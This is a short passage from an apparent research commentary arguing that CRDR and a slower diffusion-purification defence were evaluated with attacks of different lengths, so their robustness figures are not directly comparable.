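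Fast and slow defences are hard to compare when they are tested with attacks of different lengths. Räber and colleagues describe CRDR as about as robust as diffusion purifiers while using far less computation, based on 35.88% for CRDR after ten attack steps and 42.15% for Lee and Kim's defence. CRDR no longer looks comparable after 400 steps, but Lee and Kim's figure comes from only 20 steps, though each averages 20 runs. Extending that attack to 400 steps would take 8,000 purifications per image, or about 78 hours on an A100. Part of the slower defence's lead may therefore exist because longer attacks on it take too much computation to run as a standard test. An attacker with one valuable target has less reason to limit computation, since 78 hours on one card is a modest expense for a single image.
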